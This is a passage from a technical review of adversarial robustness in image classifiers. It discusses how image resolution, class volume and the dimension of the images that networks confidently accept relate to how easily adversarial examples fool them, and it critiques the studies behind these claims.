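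This proof relies on the separation between the sets and never uses their volumes. In Pal and colleagues' example, one class lies inside a small cap on a high-dimensional sphere and another is spread evenly over the rest. The density of the first class rises so steeply towards the cap's centre that its points are equally likely to be at any distance from the centre up to 0.1. If the classifier's boundary is at the edge of the cap, a step of 0.01 can fool it on about 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, although the second class fills nearly the whole sphere. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem about separated CIFAR-10 classes, the proof shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn it from a limited number of images.

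### Seeds, food and AI-generated images

The most extensive test of resolution so far comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of the seeds of 15 vegetables.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

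For each dataset and resolution, they combined four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, making 192 networks in all. Three of the designs (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) were pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. One version of each network had no defence, and the others used adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or an AI filter that removes noise.

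The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the network mislabelled the image. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared change per value within which the attack fooled the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution, along with the equivalent typical change per value, in brightness levels out of 255, and total l_2 change.

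| Dataset and measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds: mean squared change | 6.67 × 10^-4 | 1.00 × 10^-4 | 7.36 × 10^-5 | 4.32 × 10^-5 |
| Seeds: brightness levels | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Seeds: total l_2 change | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food: mean squared change | 3.15 × 10^-4 | 1.49 × 10^-4 | 8.65 × 10^-5 | 5.66 × 10^-5 |
| Food: brightness levels | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
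| Food: total l_2 change | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Generators: mean squared change | 7.11 × 10^-5 | 3.75 × 10^-5 | 6.48 × 10^-6 | 3.28 × 10^-6 |
| Generators: brightness levels | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Generators: total l_2 change | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

At higher resolution, the mean squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell by a factor of 6 to 22 across the three datasets, but the total l_2 distance grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report only the change per pixel and conclude that adversarial examples get easier to craft. Change per pixel is the right measure of visibility, but the same networks probably resist random noise of a given strength per pixel better at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64.

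Under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' law for untrained networks, the total distance stays constant, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. If robustness per pixel did not depend on resolution, the mean squared change would not fall at all. For all 16 food networks, the fall was between these two values, ranging from 5-fold to 28-fold. On the generator task, the mean squared change fell by clearly more than 39-fold for seven of the 16 networks, all MobileNets or ResNets. It fell 342-fold for an adversarially trained MobileNet that was the most robust network at 64 × 64. The table does not show this fall because a different network was the most robust at 400 × 400.

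High-resolution networks were also more accurate on unaltered images. When the changes were very small, they could therefore still make fewer errors in total.

In the second half of the study, the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. At 64 × 64 pixels, this took a change 1.9 times as long, on average, as producing any wrong label. At 400 × 400, the ratio was 1.5 for seeds and 1.6 for food, but 2.0 for the generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 as d grows if every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube and the classes' densities stay bounded. Their measurements suggest that real classes violate the second condition.

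### How much of the cube a class fills

To estimate the volume of a class, the researchers drew a box around its images, aligned with the class's principal components. The box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions. Even at 96 × 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 values, while a class of seeds has 300 photographs. They therefore limited this part of the study to images between 32 and 96 pixels a side, and produced at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

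They write the volume of the box as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller share of the cube per dimension. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels, 1.34 at 48 × 48, 1.82 at 64 × 64 and 2.91 at 96 × 96. For food it rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for the generators from 1.28 to 2.70. Because λ rises with resolution, the volume falls faster than exponentially over this range.

At 32 × 32 pixels, the box around a typical class of seeds has a volume of about 10^-1,067 (0.80 × 3,072 ≈ 2,458, divided by 2.303 to convert to a power of ten). A cube with sides of 0.45 has the same volume. At 96 × 96 pixels, the volume is about 10^-34,941, equal to that of a cube with sides of 0.054.

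At 96 × 96 pixels, an l_infinity ball of radius 8/255, with sides of 0.063, has about 10^1697 times the volume of the box around an entire class. The ball around one photograph still probably doesn't contain most of the others in its class, because the box is long in a few directions and extremely thin in most. So a defended region may cover hardly any of the class it is meant to protect, even when it has far more volume.

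The estimates also show that the cube theorem's bound is far from useful for these images. If a class lies in a box of volume exp(−λd), U_c is at least exp(λd). For large d, the bound is then above zero only if the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π, whereas the attacks needed less than 0.001. For λ = 0.80, the threshold is 0.25, equivalent to moving every value by half its range. For λ = 2.91, it is 0.93, close to swapping black and white at every pixel.

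Attacks can get easier while classes shrink, because a bound that rules nothing out doesn't guarantee safety. In the extreme case of the enlarged digits, the classes have no volume, so λ is infinite for every b above 1, yet the limit for the best classifier is the same per pixel as for the original digits. The boxes also don't measure the separation between classes, which Pal and colleagues' positive result requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider measuring it generally intractable for real images.

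### Boxes, copies and pretrained networks

Some of the rise in λ comes from the method. When the number of images is only slightly above the number of dimensions, a sample underestimates the spread in its thinnest directions. For 30,000 independent images of pure Gaussian noise, random-matrix theory implies that this would raise λ by about 0.37 between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, compared with the 2.11 measured for seeds. The error could be larger for the seeds because the 30,000 images of each kind come from only 300 photographs. Rotation and filtering also tend to smooth fine detail, which makes the box thinner. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. Neighbouring pixels almost certainly become more alike at higher resolution, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

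Adversarial training may also have used a much weaker attacker per pixel at high resolution, which would weaken the attack results. The attacker took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If these were l_2 steps, as is usual for this attack, the total change was at most 2, which allows about 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 × 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400 × 400. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the change per pixel fixed, which may be why adversarial training removed the effect of resolution in their experiment. But in the 2026 study, networks without adversarial training also became easier to fool at higher resolution, so the weaker attacker can't be the whole explanation.

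CLIP resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels and uses the same encoder weights at every input resolution, so submitting a larger image gives the attacker more freedom without changing the network's size. An attacker who submits a 64 × 64 image can make only the smooth changes that survive enlargement, while one who submits a 256 × 256 image can also alter fine detail. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed to fool CLIP on food images fell from 3.99 × 10^-6 at 64 × 64 to 1.11 × 10^-6 at 256 × 256. Because the encoder was identical, the fall must come from the images, the small classifier on top, or the attacker's extra freedom.

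The other three designs were pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on the new images. This pretraining may suit them to some resolutions better than others, and the study has no networks trained from scratch for comparison.

Some of the changes are also too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. On the generator task at 400 × 400 pixels, the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 with a typical change of 0.06 brightness levels. Saving the image would round most of such a change away, unless the attacker concentrated it in a few pixels.

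### Geometry or architecture?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and the distribution of real images, or from the design of neural networks. For enlarged digits and grey borders, it comes from the networks and their training, because in both cases a simple preprocessing step makes a classifier as robust as it was on the original images.

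A similar argument applies to real photographs. A robust network for 64 × 64 images can classify 256 × 256 photographs if an added first step averages each 4 × 4 block of pixels. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier has the same accuracy as the small network and tolerates at least as much change per pixel. Extra pixels therefore can't lower the best robustness per pixel possible at a given accuracy. The argument requires training the small network on images shrunk by averaging, whereas the 2026 study shrank them differently. The most robust food network in the study tolerated about half as much change per value at 256 × 256 as at 64 × 64, which suggests a failure of training rather than a limit set by dimension.

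The averaging classifier also discards the fine detail that makes high-resolution networks more accurate. An attacker can erase or imitate faint detail with a small change, so networks that use it may gain accuracy but lose robustness. That would fit the large falls on the generator task, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that networks rely on weak cues. On the twelve ImageNet classes, however, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with full-size photographs, so the extra detail helped, at least against small attacks.

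## The images a classifier accepts as a cat: their dimension and their distance from other images

Networks often label images far outside the defended region with high confidence, so another way to study a network's weaknesses is to look at all the images it confidently labels as, say, a cat.

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs in the cube to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for that class. For the class "cat", it contains every image the network accepts as a cat. They found that in ordinary networks the accepted images seem to vary in almost as many dimensions as there are pixel values, while photographs of one class vary in about 20. They propose that this mismatch causes adversarial examples and that a network can't become robust without removing it.

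### Sampling the region and counting its dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues sampled this region with the procedure from the volume count, which adjusts uniform noise in small steps and stops when the network accepts it. They collected up to a million images per class this way and applied two measures of dimension.

The first is the participation ratio. Let λ_1, …, λ_D be the variances of the samples along their principal components. The ratio is then

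(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

If the samples vary in three directions, each with a variance of 4, the ratio is 144/48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the directions that matter. When the ratio is 10, the ten largest components typically account for 70–80% of the variance.

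The other measure uses only the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. Suppose the second-nearest is at distance r. If the data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere on the surface within that distance, so it lies within r/2 with probability 1/2^d. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases for points on a wire, a quarter for points on a sheet, and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method estimates d from the observed ratios of the two distances. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). In their tests, it gave 2.01 for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube.

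In high dimensions, this second estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponential in d. Salvatore and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds because the estimates were still rising at a million samples.

### Nearly every dimension, even for gibberish

The table compares accepted images with real photographs for networks that had no adversarial training.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: accepted images | Participation ratio: photographs | Two neighbours: accepted images | Two neighbours: photographs |
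| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | About 2,650 | 10–11 | At least 412 | 21–23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption and has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined its accepted region as all images that score at least 0.6 for a given caption. For "an image of a cat", noise scores about 0.25 and a real photograph of a cat only about 0.3, so the threshold excludes typical photographs of what the caption describes.

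CLIP's accepted region for the nonsense caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about the same dimension as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like noise. The high dimension of the bedroom region is therefore not evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

### Robust networks have smaller estimates

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The accepted images of more robust networks tended to have a lower dimension by both measures. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate about 150, still well above the values of 10 and 24 for the photographs. The trend also held for nine ImageNet classes, with a threshold of 0.8.

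Recognisable samples appeared only in the classes with the lowest estimates.

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise in every class |
| 60% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable in these two classes |
| 71% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable in these three classes |

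On ImageNet, the samples from the most robust networks showed textures and parts of objects.

Even where the number of dimensions fell, most of the remaining ones differed from the main directions in which photographs vary. Salvatore and colleagues compared these with the main directions in which the accepted images vary. For ordinary networks, the two sets overlapped no more than chance would predict, and for the most robust networks only slightly more. Photographs also vary mostly in broad patterns and little in fine detail. Samples from ordinary networks varied equally in both, and samples from robust networks fell in between.

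### How many dimensions do photographs have?

The comparison depends on the estimated dimension of photographs, which varies a good deal with the method. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, they applied it to images from BigGAN, an image generator controlled by a list of numbers. When they let only ten of the numbers vary, the estimate was near 10. They also tried the two-neighbour method, but found its results unreasonable on some images.

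Checking the neighbour-based method at ten dimensions doesn't show that it works at a hundred. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced a method that doesn't use neighbours. A diffusion model learns which way to move a slightly noisy image to remove the noise. If the images lie on a surface, these moves lead straight back to it, so the number of independent directions among them is the codimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this method gives 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and that the neighbour-based estimates were severely too low.

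Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use diffusion models to estimate the dimension of the set of photographs. If photographs lie on a k-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, halving a small amount of added noise multiplies the density at a photograph by about 2^(D−k), so k can be calculated from the growth in density. Their estimates for natural images depended on the design of the diffusion model, and they don't claim to know the true dimension of any photograph, but their ranking of images from simple to complex was more reliable.

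There may be no single true dimension. Facco and colleagues scattered points around a flat two-dimensional sheet, with a little noise in 20 other directions. The two-neighbour estimate of the dimension was 2 with about 1,000 points, but it rose with more points because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to affect it. Photographs also contain camera noise, so a large enough sample of them would presumably give a far higher estimate.

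This matters little for ordinary networks, because 3,060 is far above any estimate for photographs, but it matters more for the most robust networks. If CIFAR-10 photographs have more than 100 dimensions, as a handwritten 9 seems to, then a two-neighbour estimate of 150 is not obviously too high. However, that estimate is a lower bound, and the participation ratios of 250 and 10 still differ by a factor of 25.

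*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, where Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. But it also reports that 98 components account for 90% of the variance, in which case the ratio as defined above can't exceed 121. The 260 must therefore measure something else, so it doesn't show that the most robust networks have already matched photographs.

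### An ellipsoid in the cube

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to adversarial examples by modelling the accepted region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in the D-dimensional space. They ask how far a random image is from this ellipsoid.

The image and the ellipsoid's centre are both uniformly random, so their difference has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every direction. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is completely flat, the image has to travel the whole difference, which adds (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid extends about R, the root mean square of its semi-axes. The expected squared l_2 distance is therefore about

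(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R.

They draw the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for d = 20, 470 for d = 250, 262 for d = 1,500 and 11 for d = 3,072. Two random images have a squared distance of 512, so a random image is almost as far from a 20-dimensional ellipsoid as from another random image.

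In the simulation, the squared distance at full dimension was about 50, while the formula predicts 11. The formula understates the distance because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, and the ellipsoid's shortest axes extend only 6 from the centre. Solving for the nearest point exactly gives about 52.

An l_infinity attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can move an image by an l_2 distance of at most 1.74. Even a full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically 7.1 away, about four times as far as such an attack can reach. The model explains why a region that extends in more directions tends to be closer to random images, but not why changes too small to see are enough to fool a network.

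The model also fails for robust networks. At d = 250 it predicts a squared distance of 470 to the accepted region, but attacks within a squared distance of 3 fool the best CIFAR-10 networks on about a fifth of test images. Part of this mismatch arises because an attacker needs only to cause any wrong label, which is easier than reaching one particular class at 90% confidence, as the model assumes.

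The ellipsoid is an odd stand-in for a region of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues chose its axes to match the volume they estimated for an ordinary network's region. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with those axes has about 10^275 times the volume of the whole cube, although the accepted region is only part of the cube.

### Distance may depend on volume instead

Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far their sampler moved each image on real networks. The average squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and close to zero for those with the highest. When they started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern across networks. All these distances are upper limits, since the sampler may not take the shortest route.

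The inequality behind the cube theorem gives another explanation, based on volume rather than dimension. Any set that fills at least 10^-100 of the cube is within an l_2 distance of 8.5 (a squared distance of 72) of at least half of all noise images. If a robust network's accepted region is at a squared distance of 600 from most noise, it must fill less than 10^-800 of the cube. The accepted regions of two networks can therefore have the same dimension but be at very different distances from noise.

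Strictly speaking, the region of images to which a network gives more than a 90% probability of being a cat has 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if it gives one image a 95% probability of being a cat, it gives every image in some small ball around that image more than 90%. The ball has 3,072 dimensions, so the region that contains it does too.

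Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) note in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that the boundaries between labels are surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space, so counting dimensions can't tell two networks apart. They instead estimate the size of the boundary from the volume of a thin layer around it. For convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, smaller boundaries were associated with higher accuracy.

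The images that people accept as cats are full-dimensional too, because someone who sees a cat in a photograph still sees it after a faint change to any of the 3,072 values. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs that somebody took, which are a small part of what people would accept. A fair comparison would sample human judgments the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled networks, and nobody has done that.

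### How much of the spread comes from the noise?

If the true dimension is always 3,072, the estimates measure how widely the samples are spread, and that depends on where the sampler starts. Chun and colleagues show that a participation ratio from N samples is too low, by roughly this rule when the samples include every coordinate:

1/(measured ratio) = 1/N + 1/(true ratio).

For pure uniform noise, the true ratio equals the number of values in each image. A million noise images would therefore give a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 130,800 at ImageNet's. Salvatore and colleagues report similar figures for ordinary networks, about 3,060 and just over 130,000. (CLIP's 135,000 is slightly more than a million samples should give, perhaps because the sample was larger.) The two-neighbour estimates are also close to those for noise. By a rough calculation, a million noise images would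 give about 450 and 3,400, and the reported lower bounds are 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and 3,450 for CLIP.

So for these networks, Salvatore and colleagues would have got nearly the same numbers by measuring the noise before the sampler changed it, as expected if the sampler barely has to move an image before the network accepts it. The experiment shows that almost any noise image has an accepted "cat" and an accepted "truck" very close to it, but it doesn't measure how far the accepted region extends. If the sampler had started from photographs and moved them just as little, the accepted images would have had a participation ratio close to that of the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did start from photographs to measure distances, but they give no dimensions for those samples.

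Part of the correlation between distance and dimension also comes from starting the sampler at noise. Where the sampler hardly moves the images, they stay as spread out as the noise, so a short distance guarantees a high dimension estimate. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The threshold of 0.9 may contribute too. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks give them only 60–70%. A robust network's accepted region therefore leaves out most real photographs of the class, and the sampler has to reach images more extreme than a typical photograph. Setting each network's threshold at the confidence it has in real photographs would make the comparison fairer.

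The sampler also varied slightly between networks, because it sometimes needed momentum or added noise, mostly on the robust ones. It failed altogether in two cases, including the horse class of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. Salvatore and colleagues also left out defences that work by hiding the gradient.

### Does robustness require a low dimension?

A classifier can be robust to adversarial examples even if the regions it accepts are high-dimensional. Salvatore and colleagues are therefore wrong to say, as a general claim, that adversarial examples can't be solved unless networks' accepted regions become as low-dimensional as people's. Suppose every image in one class has a mean brightness of 0.2 and every image in the other has 0.8. A classifier that compares the mean with 0.5 gets every image right, and no l_infinity change smaller than 0.3, almost ten times the usual radius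 of 8/255, can alter its output. Noise has a mean brightness very close to 0.5, so if the classifier's confidence rises steeply on either side of 0.5, a tiny step takes the sampler from noise into either class. Both accepted regions would then have a participation ratio of almost 3,072. The classifier is robust despite its boundary being close to noise, because the boundary is far from the images in both classes.

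The claim could still be true of networks that recognise photographs, where no such simple rule works. The evidence is the correlation across the 18 networks. None of them was trained to reduce the dimension, so a third factor, such as the strength of the adversarial training, could explain both the low estimates and the robustness. A better test would train networks to have low-dimensional accepted regions without adversarial training, and then attack them.

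An earlier study by Fort and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, found the opposite trend. They took a photograph of another class, drew a random flat slice of the input space through it, and searched the slice for an image that the network gave at least a 50% probability of being in the target class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs before this search succeeds, the higher the dimension of the accepted region. For CIFAR-10 classes, the accepted regions all had dimensions above 3,000. Wider networks and larger training sets gave higher dimensions, and networks with higher dimensions performed better on images with random noise, blur and similar damage. Averaging several networks was the only technique that improved performance while lowering the dimension.

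The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Fort and colleagues tested resistance to random damage in networks trained without an attacker, while Salvatore and colleagues tested resistance to attacks. Their methods also measure different properties of the same kind of region. One measures how easily a random slice hits the region, and the other measures how widely a set of samples is spread. The claim that lower dimension means more robustness holds for only one of these measures and one kind of robustness.

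The animals may also be recognisable because of how the sampler works. It follows the network's gradient, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites earlier findings that the gradients of robust networks tend to line up with features that people can see. Each step would then add something horse-like, so the samples would look like horses, and their participation ratio would be low because many of them received similar additions.

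Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Salvatore and colleagues by the end of November 2026, but one study tested whether robust networks and people agree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used BigGAN to make 1,008 images. For each image, two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

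Each of the four networks agreed with people on 49–51% of the images designed to make it and another network disagree. The average had to be near 50%, because every human answer matches exactly one of the two networks, but one network could have done clearly better than the others, and none did. A network that shared people's boundaries would have scored about 86%, which is how often a person's answer matched the majority of the other participants. The networks did no better on images where all ten people who judged them agreed.

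Reznik and colleagues also showed the images to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. But all 17 ranked near the top of RobustBench, so the study could have missed a trend that appears over the full range of robust accuracy, from 0% upwards. The study also did not measure the dimension of any accepted region.
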